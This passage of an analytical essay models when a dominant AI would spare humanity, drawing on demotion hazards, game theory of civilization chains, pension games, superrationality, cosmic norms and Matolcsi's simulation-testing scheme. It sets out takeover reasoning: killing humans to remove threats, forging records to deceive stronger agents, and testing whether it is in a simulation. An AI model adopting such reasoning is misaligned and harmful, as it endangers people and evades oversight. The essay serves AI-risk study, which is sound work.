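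Even so, sparing humans takes so few resources that an AI could usually afford to do both. The two conflict when the people it would spare are themselves a possible cause of its demotion, as in Soares's worry that they might build a rival AI. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked in *But why would the AI kill us?*

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about an AI that wants above all to preserve itself. Eliminating humans would guarantee that they never threatened it again. Such an AI might make a deal with humans while it was weak, but according to the paper, the deal would probably last only until the AI could take over.

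The strength of Soares's objection depends on how much of the danger comes from humans. Let p now be the chance of demotion by everyone else, and let h be the extra chance that comes from leaving humans alive. (To keep the algebra short, ignore discounting and suppose that the AI can expect no mercy if it kills them.) Sparing humans recovers a fraction q·s of the loss whenever demotion happens, but it also exposes the AI to a risk h that it could have removed. With linear utility, sparing them is worthwhile only if

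(p + h)·q·s > h + c.

If humans are the only danger, p is zero and the condition becomes h·q·s > h + c, which can never hold because q·s is at most 1. Killing humans would remove the whole risk, while sparing them would recover at most part of the loss. If there are other dangers and q and s are both one-fifth, the condition holds only if h is less than about 4% of p, even when c is negligible.

Shulman's guards, which would take few resources, would make h smaller, and so would the sabotage of human research that Salib described. Christiano thought a moderately advanced civilization could easily get the danger from humans below one in a billion. If supervision reduced the danger to that level, h would be small enough whenever the chance of demotion by others was above about one in 40 million.

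Cheap supervision therefore answers Soares's objection, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to spare anyone. An AI that feared only humans could make itself safe either by guarding them or by killing them, and once it was safe it would need no mercy. The argument for protection needs a danger that would remain even if every human were dead:

| Who might demote the AI | When the danger is greatest | Can the AI remove it? | Effect on the case for protection |
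|---|---|---|---|
| A rival AI that already exists | Early | Not by killing humans | Favorable while the danger lasts |
| Its own successor | When the AI chooses to build one | Yes, by waiting | Weak |
| An alien civilization | After many millions of years | No | Favorable if the AI is very patient |
| Humans with a new AI | Early | Yes, by guarding or killing them | Unfavorable |

### Combining likelihood with delay

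Suppose first that the hazard rate λ never changes. The probability that the AI is still dominant after t years is e^(−λt), and a benefit at that date has the weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Adding up the discounted chance of demotion over all future years gives

p·D = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt)·e^(−ρt) dt = λ/(λ + ρ).

With a constant hazard the AI is certain to lose power eventually, so p is 1 and only the timing matters. The results for different hazards and discount rates are:

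| Hazard per year | No discounting | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One in a billion | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose an AI must decide whether to delay its expansion by a month to keep Earth habitable, where q and s are again one-fifth and the hazard is 0.1% a year. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected gain from delaying is 4% of 0.09, or 0.0036 of the AI's total resources. This exceeds the 0.0008 it loses by waiting, so it spares humans. At a discount rate of 10%, the gain falls to 0.0004 and the loss rises to 0.0083, so it refuses to delay.

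The danger from aliens alone would not persuade even the first of these AIs. At a hazard of one in a billion and a discount rate of 1%, the expected gain is 4 × 10⁻⁹, about 200,000 times too small to justify a month's delay. The delay would be worthwhile only if the discount rate were below about 0.002% a year, a rate at which a benefit takes more than 30,000 years to lose half its weight. A perfectly patient AI would gain 4% of everything by giving up less than a billionth. Nobody knows what discount rate a dominant AI would have, and measurements of how current models value the future are at best a hint.

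Economic growth can offset some of the discounting, because with linear utility a fifth of everything is worth more when there is more of everything. Economists usually treat growth as a reason to discount more, since people who expect to be richer later will value an extra dollar less, but that reason doesn't apply when utility is linear. If the AI's resources grow by a fraction g each year, the discount rate in the formula becomes ρ − g, provided that g is smaller than ρ. With a hazard of 0.1%, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 9%, p·D is 0.09 instead of 0.01. The AI still refuses the month's delay because the loss from waiting is 0.0083, as before, and the gain is now about half of that instead of a twentieth.

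Growth cannot stay that fast forever. An AI that expands through space at a constant speed controls a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out, so its yearly growth rate after t years is roughly 3/t. That is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. For an AI with a discount rate of 1%, growth stops making up for discounting after about 300 years. So growth may offset discounting when the threat is a rival who could appear within decades, but hardly when it is aliens who are millions of years away.

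### Paying for protection every year

The basic test assumes the AI makes its whole sacrifice at the start. That suits a delay, but the AI would give up sunlight and maintain guards every year. To account for yearly sacrifices, let c be the share of each year's resources that the AI gives up until demotion, and suppose that if the stronger agent spares it, the AI keeps a share s every year forever.

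The payments continue only while the AI is dominant, so their expected discounted total is c/(λ + ρ). An income of s a year forever is worth s/ρ when it begins. Protection raises the probability of getting that income by q, and the discounted chance of demotion is λ/(λ + ρ). With linear utility, the AI should protect the weak if

q·[λ/(λ + ρ)]·(s/ρ) > c/(λ + ρ), which simplifies to q·λ·s/ρ > c.

This changes the answer for an AI that expects to keep only as large a share as it leaves to others. Under the one-time test, an AI with linear utility always refuses this exchange. If it instead gives up a share every year, the condition with s = c becomes q·λ > ρ. The AI may then accept, because it gives up the share for a limited time and benefits forever. But with a responsiveness of one-fifth and a discount rate of 1%, the hazard must exceed 5% a year, which means that the AI expects to lose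 power within about 20 years.

The result also depends on the stronger agent's mercy lasting forever, but that agent could change its mind or lose power itself. If the AI's life under the stronger agent is only as secure as its own dominance was, it loses what it kept at the same yearly rate λ, and the income is worth only s/(λ + ρ). The condition then becomes q·[λ/(λ + ρ)]·s > c. This is the basic test again, so an AI that would keep only c refuses as before.

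If mercy does last, the threat of aliens alone is enough to justify the resources it uses each year. For an AI confined to the solar system, with a discount rate of 1%, a hazard of one in a billion, and q and s each equal to one-fifth, the left side of the yearly condition is 4 × 10⁻⁹. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is about a ninth of the left side. The threat would therefore give the AI enough reason to leave Earth its sunlight every year, but not to delay its expansion by a month.

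### A danger that fades

A constant hazard is a poor description of rival AIs if a leader can make itself more secure over time. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at λ₀ and shrinks at a steady rate k, so that after t years it is λ₀e^(−kt). Added up over all future years, the hazard comes to λ₀/k, and the total chance of demotion is

p = 1 − e^(−λ₀/k).

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves about every seven years (k = 10%), the total chance of losing power is 9.5%. If it takes 70 years to halve (k = 1%), the total is 63%. Patience matters less in the first case because most of the danger comes early. A discount rate of 1% lowers the 9.5% only to an effective 8.7% or so, but it would halve p·D if the hazard stayed constant at 1%.

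If the hazard fades, an AI with good reason to spare humans today may also lose that reason later. It could leave them alive while it was worried about rivals and kill them once it felt safe. At each moment it would compare the current value of q·λ·s/ρ with what it was giving up at that moment by sparing them. With the hazard that halves every seven years, a discount rate of 1%, and q and s of one-fifth, an AI that gives up only Earth's sunlight would lose its reason to spare humans after about 180 years.

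A small danger that never fades would change this. If aliens add a constant hazard of one in a billion a year, the benefit of sparing humans never falls below the value of the sunlight, so the AI has no reason to stop sparing them. Almost any background hazard above one in 9 billion a year would be enough if humans were no threat. If they were a threat, the 4% limit would apply to the one-in-a-billion hazard, and the guards would have to keep the yearly danger from humans below roughly one in 25 billion.

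## Whether a stronger agent would reward protection of the weak

The remote danger from aliens could justify leaving Earth its sunlight, but that calculation set the responsiveness q at one-fifth only as an example. Nothing so far supports that figure, and if q is zero, protection isn't justified however likely demotion is.

A positive q is hard to explain because the stronger agent gained nothing from the AI's protection of humans, and by sparing the AI it would give up resources it could take. The usual suggestion, as in the comparison with insurance, is that the stronger agent may also meet something stronger one day.

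### A chain of civilizations

Picture a series of civilizations, each of which discovers the one before it and is much stronger. Whenever two of them meet, the stronger one can take everything or share:

| Choice of the stronger civilization | Its own payoff | Payoff of the weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 3 | 0 |
| Share | 2 | 2 |

A civilization in the middle of the chain has two encounters, one as the stronger party and one as the weaker. It ends up with a total of 4 if everybody shares, compared with 3 if everybody takes. But the weak cannot make the strong share, because they cannot retaliate.

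When the strong share, they lose 1 and the weak gain 2. Under the basic test, a civilization should therefore share if 2·p·q·D is greater than 1, meaning that the effective chance, p·q·D, is greater than one-half.

Game theorists call a pattern of behavior an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. Universal selfishness is an equilibrium here because if every stronger civilization takes everything no matter what, q is zero, and a civilization that shares loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

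If every civilization treats others as they treated those weaker than themselves, then q is 1, because a civilization is certain to receive mercy if it shares and certain not to if it takes everything. Sharing is then worthwhile as long as p·D exceeds one-half. So kindness can sustain itself too, but only once it is already the custom, because a kind civilization in a selfish universe would lose resources by sharing and gain no protection.

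Copying in this literal way can fail to deter plunder. Suppose civilization 2 has taken everything from civilization 1. Civilization 3 is then supposed to plunder civilization 2, but if it does, civilization 4 will see that civilization 3 plundered a weaker party and will plunder it too. When p·D is above one-half, civilization 3 is better off sharing. The threat against civilization 2 is therefore not credible, and civilization 2 could have plundered civilization 1 and still expected civilization 3 to share with it.

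The solution is for a civilization to lose its good standing only if it plunders one that was itself in good standing. If civilization 2 has lost its standing, civilization 3 can then punish it by plundering it without consequences, and will do so because plundering yields 3 and sharing yields 2. This makes the threat of punishment credible. But to judge civilization 3, civilization 4 must now know how civilization 2 treated civilization 1, and to judge that, it must know how civilization 1 treated anyone weaker still.

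The payoffs also assume that the weak gain twice what the strong lose, so sharing creates value. If both sides have linear utility and are dividing a fixed stock of resources, the weak gain only what the strong give up. If every agent in the chain left a fifth of everything to the one below it, each would give up as much as it could hope to keep. An agent with linear utility refuses that trade under the basic test. The earlier examples in which a demoted AI keeps a fifth of all resources therefore require a stronger agent to give up far more for the AI than the AI gave up for humans.

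The chain works much better among agents with modest wants. If one of the billions of galaxies within reach could satisfy nearly all of an agent's wants, giving it that galaxy would benefit it greatly and take almost nothing from the giver.

### Pensions and memory

Economists have studied the same structure in pensions. Peter Hammond introduced a "Pension Game" in a 1975 chapter, *Charity*, and *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) describes it. People live for two periods, with an income when young, nothing when old, and no way to save. The young can support the old, who can do nothing for them in return. A young person might still pay, expecting the next generation to support those who paid and abandon those who did not. The young person corresponds to a newly dominant agent, and the old person to the agent it has displaced.

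Hammond showed that such payments can continue in every period and leave people better off. Rangel worked out when this is possible in a similar game. In every period, the person who pays must do at least as well, counting their later pension, as if nobody ever paid. In Rangel's version, if somebody fails to pay, the next generation withholds that person's pension without being punished for it, and payments then resume, so only the offender suffers.

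Because the condition must hold in every period, a failure at the top of a chain of civilizations can spread to those below. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of meeting a stronger civilization is 90% for a young civilization, 70% for an older one and 40% for the oldest, and nobody discounts the future. With the payoffs above, the oldest takes everything because 40% is less than one-half. The second-oldest then can't expect mercy from the oldest, so it takes everything too. The young one does the same for the same reason, despite its 90% chance of meeting someone stronger.

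Nobody can punish the last and strongest agent for being selfish. If the others know which agent is last, the one below it has no reason to expect a reward for protecting the weak, so it may act selfishly too, and the same reasoning can continue down the chain. Pension systems avoid this problem as long as there is always another generation. A chain of civilizations avoids it only if even the strongest believes that a stronger one may well exist.

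*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) reached a more hopeful result for organizations whose members come and go. Almost any outcome that benefits everyone can last if members live long enough and overlap for long enough. But Rangel explains that in the organizations Kandori and others studied, all the members act in every period and affect everyone then alive. The others can retaliate for years against a member who cheats, though nothing can motivate members in the last period of their lives. Such an organization resembles a group of AIs sharing power over a long time more than a conquest, which happens once.

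Kandori also assumed that members know everything that happened before they joined. The economist V. Bhaskar dropped that assumption in a model of pensions. In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998), he found that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out payments from young to old, unless people choose partly at random.

Suppose each civilization in the chain can find out only how the one it has just met treated the one below. Civilization 4 knows what civilization 3 did to civilization 2, but not what civilization 2 did to civilization 1. Civilization 3 therefore faces the same consequences for plundering civilization 2 whether or not civilization 2 deserved it, and will make the same choice either way. As a result, civilization 2 gains nothing by having been kind to civilization 1.

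A longer memory does not help if it is still limited. No civilization has a reason to act on the oldest event it can see, because the next civilization will not be able to see that event. Once that event is ignored, the same reasoning applies to the next-oldest one, and so on.

The one exception is if civilization 3 were exactly indifferent between sharing and taking, because it could then let civilization 2's record decide. Bhaskar showed that strategies of this kind can keep payments going even when people know little about the past. But the strategies are fragile, because a slight private leaning toward generosity or meanness in each person removes the indifference they depend on. In an earlier version of the work, *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded* (1994), the only outcome to survive such small variations was the one with no payments.

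Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, extended this to a wide class of games in which players move one at a time, including games where one player lives forever and remembers everything. In their example, a chain store faces a new competitor in every period. It wants to deter later competitors by fighting early ones, but each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period. If the payoffs vary slightly at random, the store cannot build a reputation, so competitors always enter and it never fights them. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation fails in some games if newcomers see only recent history.

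These results might not apply to an AI, because its memory need not be short. A stronger agent that captured it could read its files, including whatever it had learned about the agents before it. Each successive agent could then inherit a complete history.

### If the AI can fake its record

The trouble with those files is that the AI keeps them, and an AI that had killed everyone would have every reason to edit them. Let f be the probability that a stronger agent rewards protection when it believes in it. Let a be the probability that an AI which really protected the weak can convince that agent, and b the probability that an AI which did not can convince it anyway. Then

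q = f·(a − b).

If half of all stronger agents reward protection, and an honest AI convinces them 90% of the time while a dishonest one convinces them 60% of the time, then q is 15%. If better forgery raises b, the dishonest AI's success rate, to 90%, q falls to zero. The honest AI still has the same chance of mercy as before, but none of that chance comes from having protected the weak.

Living humans would be harder to fake than a file, so an AI that wanted to prove its record of protecting humans would have a reason to keep people alive until the stronger agent arrived. But a few thousand people might serve as evidence about as well as 8 billion. Light that has already left Earth would be even harder to alter, though the stronger agent would need telescopes large enough to use it.

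### Property rights

The stronger agent might also protect the AI without knowing its history. Bhaskar (1994) suggested that money might make up for a society's limited memory. A person who holds money has usually given something up for it, and a shopkeeper can accept it without finding out what that was. A land title works similarly, since a buyer needs to know who owns the land today but not how past owners behaved.

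Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby civilizations, has long argued that people should rely more on law than on shared values for protection from more capable machines. His argument also applies to an AI that expects newer AIs to overtake it. If it owns property, it will want to keep it after being overtaken, and the newer AIs will be in the same position when even newer ones appear. All of them therefore benefit from a practice of letting owners keep their property even when they can no longer defend it. An AI that seized human property would weaken this practice, which it expects to need itself.

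Markets can strengthen this interest. In Rangel's example, shareholders of a publicly traded company will pay for investments that mature long after they have sold their shares, because the investments raise the price they get. An aging AI might sell what it owned to a newcomer in the same way, provided the newcomer preferred buying it to seizing it.

The main objection is that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything from humans. Human societies have often protected property selectively. European settlers in North America carefully recorded which settler owned which land while taking that land from the people who already lived there. For humans to be safe, AIs must believe that a practice of respecting property is less secure if it excludes humans than if it includes them.

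There is some reason to think a stronger agent would reward protection of the weak. If today's dominant AI excludes everyone less capable than itself, the next one can draw the line a little higher and exclude it too. A rule that covers all existing owners leaves less room for this. But AIs might find another obvious place to draw the line, such as the ability to sign and keep contracts at machine speed, which would protect every future AI and exclude humans.

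Even if humans kept their property, it would protect only people who owned something. An AI could outbid most people for farmland and energy and let them starve without stealing anything. Property rights are also of little use against a civilization from another star, which has no stake in Earth's system of ownership. Property rights raise q mainly when the stronger agent is a newer AI from the same society.

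### Agents that reason alike

Rewards and property both require the stronger agent to know something about the AI, even if only what it owns. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes an argument for protection that doesn't require this knowledge. It starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised.

Twenty people each receive a letter that lets them either add $2 to each other person's payoff or take $5 for themselves. Each gets $5 if they all take the money and $38 if they all give. They can't communicate, but they know that they all reason in similar ways, so someone who gives can expect most of the others to give as well. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

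Oesterheld then arranges the players in a line that he calls a donation ladder. Each person can add $5 to the payoff of the next person down or keep $2. No one can give to the person above, so recipients can't repay the people who gave to them. But if nobody knows their place on the ladder, someone who gives has reason to expect that the person above, who reasons the same way, has given too.

Oesterheld applies this to civilizations that hide from one another, so that none knows whether it is the strongest. One civilization discovers a primitive neighbor with weak defenses, and advisers recommend destroying the neighbor for its resources. He thinks the civilization has good reasons to refuse if its decision is closely enough correlated with the decisions of others.

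How closely the two agents' decisions must be correlated depends on the stakes. In Oesterheld's calculation, an agent should cooperate if the benefit to the other agent, multiplied by a measure of correlation, exceeds its own sacrifice. The measure is the probability that the other agent cooperates if this one does, minus the probability that it cooperates if this one does not. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the measure is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, so the benefit must be more than five-thirds of the sacrifice.

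This measure plays the same role as q. In the chain of civilizations, where the weak gain twice what the strong give up, a q of 0.6 would be enough if p·D were above five-sixths. Unlike with a q that depends on the AI's record, the AI gains nothing by forging that record, because an AI that secretly killed everyone and faked the evidence would still have to expect similar, stronger agents to be just as ruthless.

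Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They evaluate an act only by what it causes, and sparing humans doesn't cause mercy in an agent that never hears of it. Whether or not that agent is merciful, the AI ends up with more if it takes everything. Sparing humans might be evidence that similar agents are merciful, but on this view that evidence is no reason to spare humans. A dominant AI that followed causal decision theory would set this kind of q at zero.

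Oesterheld accepts that taking the money pays more whatever the other players do. But he finds this argument for taking it much less attractive when the other players are exact copies of oneself, because they are bound to reach the same conclusion and everyone gets $5 instead of $38. Decision theorists still disagree about who is right. Even on Oesterheld's view, the agents' decisions must actually be correlated, and an AI built on Earth may reason quite differently from an alien or from an AI trained by other methods. Oesterheld suggests that the decisions of two AIs explicitly based on the same decision theory may be more closely correlated than those of two humans.

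The argument also depends on the players not knowing their places on the ladder. If they know, the one at the top keeps the money because nobody is above it. The second then has no reason to give, nor does the third, and so on down the ladder. A chain of pensions with a known end can collapse in the same way. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide from one another partly to prevent this collapse, since the strongest would otherwise discover that it had nobody to fear.

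An "updateless" agent would avoid the collapse because it follows whatever policy it would have chosen before learning its place, and from that position giving is the better policy for everyone. But an agent that favored a fair rule while weak may be tempted to abandon it once strong.

This kind of cooperation may also exclude humans. Oesterheld argues that agents who cooperate in this way can safely leave out those who don't. A cooperator who excludes only non-cooperators has no reason to fear that similar agents will exclude it, because it cooperates. Few people decide how to treat others by asking what distant strangers with similar minds would do, and infants and animals don't. On this basis, an AI could have reason to show mercy to other AIs but not to humans.

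### Norms among powerful civilizations

Philosophers have also asked whether the most powerful agents might already have settled on common rules. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) calls these agents the cosmic host, meaning the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods or the operators of a simulation. Soares has criticized treating possible rewards from simulation operators as a ground for hope. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or one of many.

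Bostrom describes several ways its members could come to share norms. Similar pressures might lead advanced societies to develop similar values. Members that met might agree on rules, as countries do, while those that never met might work out what the others would choose and act accordingly, as Oesterheld's civilizations do. Bostrom also thinks that warring members might welcome a common rule that ended their fighting, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

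If such norms exist, an AI could have a selfish reason to respect them. Even if the host can't reach an agent today, it might be able to later, for example if the agent meets a more advanced civilization. Bostrom says that a good cosmic citizen would presumably be cooperative and respect the interests of others without asserting itself too much. An AI that had wiped out the species that built it might have difficulty convincing others that it was a good cosmic citizen.

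This raises q only if the host has norms, those norms favor mercy toward beings like humans, and some member can find out what happened on Earth and act on it. Bostrom allows that the host's members might be in conflict or act without coordination. Even if they had agreed on rules, they would have trouble enforcing them across millions of light-years. A neighbor might be able to check that an AI respected a shared border, but not what the AI had done on a planet deep inside its own territory.

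Great differences in power also make shared norms less likely. Equals have reason to agree on rules because each can hurt the others. An agent that could impose its will with almost no effort or risk doesn't need agreement, and neighbors who seem to share a norm may only be obeying that agent. The demotion argument concerns encounters between agents this unequal.

Bostrom does not assume the host would care about humans in particular. He argues it may be objectionable to build a superintelligence that serves only humans and other creatures on Earth. He also leaves open how the host would weigh its members' wishes. It might give one vote to each civilization, one vote to each joule of available energy, or more votes to the powerful. The last scheme would give an AI little reason to protect the weak.

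### Rewards for something else

A stronger agent might reward conduct that has nothing to do with protecting the weak. Rangel's work on pensions shows how easily this could happen. In it, selfish generations can keep up spending on the environment that benefits only people not yet born, if voters make each generation's pension depend on that spending. People keep paying if, and only if, their pensions are worth more to them than everything they have to pay, however much or little good the spending does.

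A chain of civilizations could use the same mechanism to enforce almost any custom that was not too burdensome. Each might spare those that had built monuments of a certain shape, or had stayed within their own galaxy. Mercy toward the weak is a more natural rule to settle on, because every agent except the strongest expects to benefit when others follow it, but agents could still settle on a different one.

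Most alternative customs would only make q smaller, because fewer of the stronger agents would care about protection. Agents that would punish protection are a greater threat. One that feared rivals might think worse of an AI for sparing a species that could build more of them. Another might prefer to deal with an AI that had used its resources as efficiently as possible. If f is now the overall probability that the AI would receive mercy only if it protected the weak, and g the probability that it would receive mercy only if it did not, then q = f − g.

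When sparing humans requires very little sacrifice, the sign of this difference matters more than its size. Suppose a perfectly patient AI has a 10% chance of demotion and would keep a fifth of all resources if it were then spared, and that sparing humans would delay it by a month. With linear utility, it should spare them if q is greater than about one in 1.2 billion, so it needs only the slightest reason to think that agents who reward protection are more common than agents who punish it. If it believes the reverse by any margin, the chance of demotion gives it a reason to kill humans.

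Nobody has evidence about which kind is more common. The chain of civilizations gives a modest reason to expect f to be larger, since agents who may lose power have a general interest in mercy and no equally general interest in cruelty. Bostrom adds that the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals. He also considers modest wants an advantage, because an agent content with one galaxy leaves more for others. Sparing humans could be a sign of both traits.

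Protecting the weak would count for little, however, if the stronger agent looked at motives. Bostrom suggests that the host might scrutinize how an agent reached a decision as well as the decision itself, and that a "hard maximizing mindset" could count against it. An AI that kept humans alive purely as insurance would have that mindset. A stronger agent that could read the AI's reasoning might give it no credit for keeping them alive.

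The AI would also have to guess whom a stronger agent counts as the weak. If it spared humans but deleted millions of younger AIs, it might then meet an agent that cared about those AIs. It might also let humans die and still satisfy a stronger agent by sparing the younger AIs. Protecting every group that might count as weak would not always take much more than protecting one, since a single month's pause could serve everyone on Earth.

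But some candidates harm others. Humans, for example, raise and kill animals in enormous numbers. If stronger agents judge by good standing and count animals among the weak, humans may have lost their standing before any AI appeared. A dominant AI could then take everything from them without losing its claim to mercy. An agent that cared about animals might even blame the AI for letting people continue. An AI that spared humans but stopped them from farming animals might satisfy more of its possible judges, though it would then be protecting people on terms they had not chosen.

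## The possibility that the AI is being tested in a simulation

The stronger agents considered so far would all arrive after the AI had taken over. But an AI could also be wrong to think it is dominant at all. If its whole world were a simulation, whoever ran the simulation could switch the AI off at any moment, so the AI would already be the weaker party without knowing it.

To account for the possibility that its dominance is mistaken, the AI replaces p, the chance of losing power later, with z, the probability that it is living in a simulation now. Discounting also has almost no effect, since the people running a test could reward the AI soon after its decision. An AI too impatient to care about aliens might therefore still care about simulators. Responsiveness still matters just as much, because a simulator might not care how the AI treats humans.

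*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about superhuman AI. Bostrom later discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture", meaning that an AI which suspects it is in a simulation may try to please whoever is running it. Matolcsi worked the idea out in detail in reply to Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argued that simulation arguments would not save anyone.

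### Matolcsi's proposal

The plan starts in a world where things go well for humans:

1. Humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals and settle a large part of the universe.
2. They spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, one that can take over its world but has not yet built much smarter successors. If software isn't convincing enough, they can use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
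3. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them. People must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe. One that fails loses the world it took over and can expect, at best, a server to run on.

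The AI must commit to sparing humans before it becomes much smarter or learns much more about the world. Otherwise it could find out whether it was in a simulation and spare humans only if it was. An AI that tries to find out before committing therefore fails the test. An AI might try by designing successors clever enough to see through the deception, or by colonizing space, which would force the simulators to model a far larger world.

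Once it has bound itself, the AI may settle the rest of the universe. If its world is real, it will become more confident of that as it spreads, but it will no longer be able to harm the humans. This removes a weakness of the argument from future demotion, under which an AI could spare people while it was worried and kill them once it felt safe.

Under Matolcsi's rough terms, he would deduct from the ten planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran copies of their minds as software. He would give it another ten for improving life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind.

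Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that wanted only to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. Greenblatt objected in the comments that other simulators could make such an AI similar offers, so humans should not expect to get everything it was willing to give up. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his proposal was likely to fail.

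Humans in worlds where they succeed give up planets to save humans in worlds where they fail, so the AI isn't being tricked, despite the essay's title. Someone who valued every additional planet equally would refuse to give up ten planets in one world to save one in another. Matolcsi accepts the exchange because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

### How large the reward must be

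Take an AI with linear utility. If its world is real, it gives up one planet by sparing humans, and if its world is a simulation, it gains ten. Sparing them is worthwhile if

10z > 1 − z,

which means that z must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were only one planet, z would have to be above one-half, and if it were half a planet, above two-thirds. A reward larger than the sacrifice lets the plan work on an AI that thinks its world is probably real.

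It also explains why humans can't use this method to get half the universe. Soares pointed out that an AI would not hand over half of everything for the chance of a smaller reward. Matolcsi agreed, which is why he asks for one planet and offers ten.

The value of z depends on how many simulations there are. Suppose humans succeed in a fraction w of worlds like ours, and that each successful world runs n simulations and pays R planets to every AI that passes. For each AI that takes over a real world, w·n/(1 − w) take over simulated ones. The condition R·z > 1 − z then becomes

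w·n·R > 1 − w.

The number of simulations and the size of the reward matter only through their product, which is the total reward that each successful world gives. A million simulations that offer ten planets each have the same effect as one that offers ten million. The total must be more than four planets if humans succeed in 20% of worlds, and about a million planets if they succeed in one world in a million.

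Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, called the huge number of simulations a distraction for much the same reason. Matolcsi agreed in the case of an AI that maximizes expected utility, but he kept the large number because a young AI might reason less carefully and be swayed by the thought that it was probably in a simulation.

Ten planets would not be enough if sparing humans delayed the AI's expansion. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy. Matolcsi therefore proposed that the simulators find out how much each AI expected to lose, then promise it significantly more. He thought people's contributions would total about one part in ten million of humanity's resources. By the formula above, that amount would make up for a month's delay if humans succeed in more than about one world in 6,000, and for a year's delay if they succeed in more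 than about one in 500.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, so that young AIs would expect to do well by ignoring humans. If AIs win far more often than humans do, each would need to run only a few. But, as Matolcsi replied, the simulations would take few resources and the rewards would take many. An AI with linear utility would not give up more for Earth than Earth was worth to it, while some humans would give up many planets.

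### Would anyone pay?

Soares saw no reason to think that simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans, when they could spend their resources on many other things. Matolcsi answered that the AI would consider who might want to simulate Earth just before an AI takeover, and that the descendants of humans were an obvious candidate. The AI might read his essay and learn that some people intended to run such simulations.

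Soares also doubted that successful humans would want to give up resources. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, so humans would do better to keep their resources together. Matolcsi replied that only a few people had to disagree. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could together supply one part in a hundred million of it, his upper estimate of what the AI would lose from a year's delay.

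It is less clear whether those 80 people would keep their word. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, argued that nobody today can bind their future self. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi thought the adult might well honor a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the money that way. Dai answered that money matters less to people the more they have, mainly because they run out of good ways to spend it. Future utilitarians might instead value each additional galaxy as much as the last, so giving up a hundred-millionth would be a real loss to them.

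Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, advised people to promise only to think the plan over carefully once the danger had passed, since bargains of this kind could expose them to blackmail. Matolcsi came to agree that nobody should make a direct promise yet. A commenter called avturchin thought uncertainty about whether people would give the reward did little harm, because a young AI would also be unsure and might put the chance at 50%. That would halve the reward's expected value, and doubling the reward would restore it.

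### How often humans succeed

A more serious objection is that humans may succeed too rarely to make up for all their failures. Soares put it in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event at the atomic scale happens in some branch of reality. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because they may be unsure how hard it is to align an AI. If it is very hard, humanity will fail in nearly all the branches that start from today.

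In an example that Matolcsi quotes, he supposes that humanity needs 75 coincidences, each with even odds, to succeed. The fraction of branches that succeed is then 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. With linear utility, the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the others even if they gave everything they had. At Ord's rate, that would compensate an AI for a delay of about four millionths of a second.

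Matolcsi thought the chance of success was far higher than that, and he saw no reason to count only branches that split off from today. Civilizations that diverged from ours 200 years ago might also include people who feared AI and later ran simulations. He suggested other ways to make success seem more common, such as simulating societies less competent than ours. An AI that took over such a society might conclude that better-run versions of humanity had succeeded elsewhere. He also considered tampering with the AI's reasoning so that it could not trust its own calculation that humans almost never succeed, though he wasn't sure this was ethical.

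Greenblatt supposed that Soares's work makes an AI takeover less likely by one in ten billion. Whether Soares or some other child was born depended on a tiny quantum event a few decades ago, so a single such event can shift the odds by about one in ten billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could be spread over the past 50 years.

But going further back leaves the survivors with many more failed civilizations to rescue and less attachment to each. Greenblatt's figure also helps less than it seems to, because if humans succeed in only one branch in ten billion, the survivors would have to spend about a sixth of everything they owned to make up for a month's delay in the others. He acknowledged that such odds would be "rough from a trade perspective".

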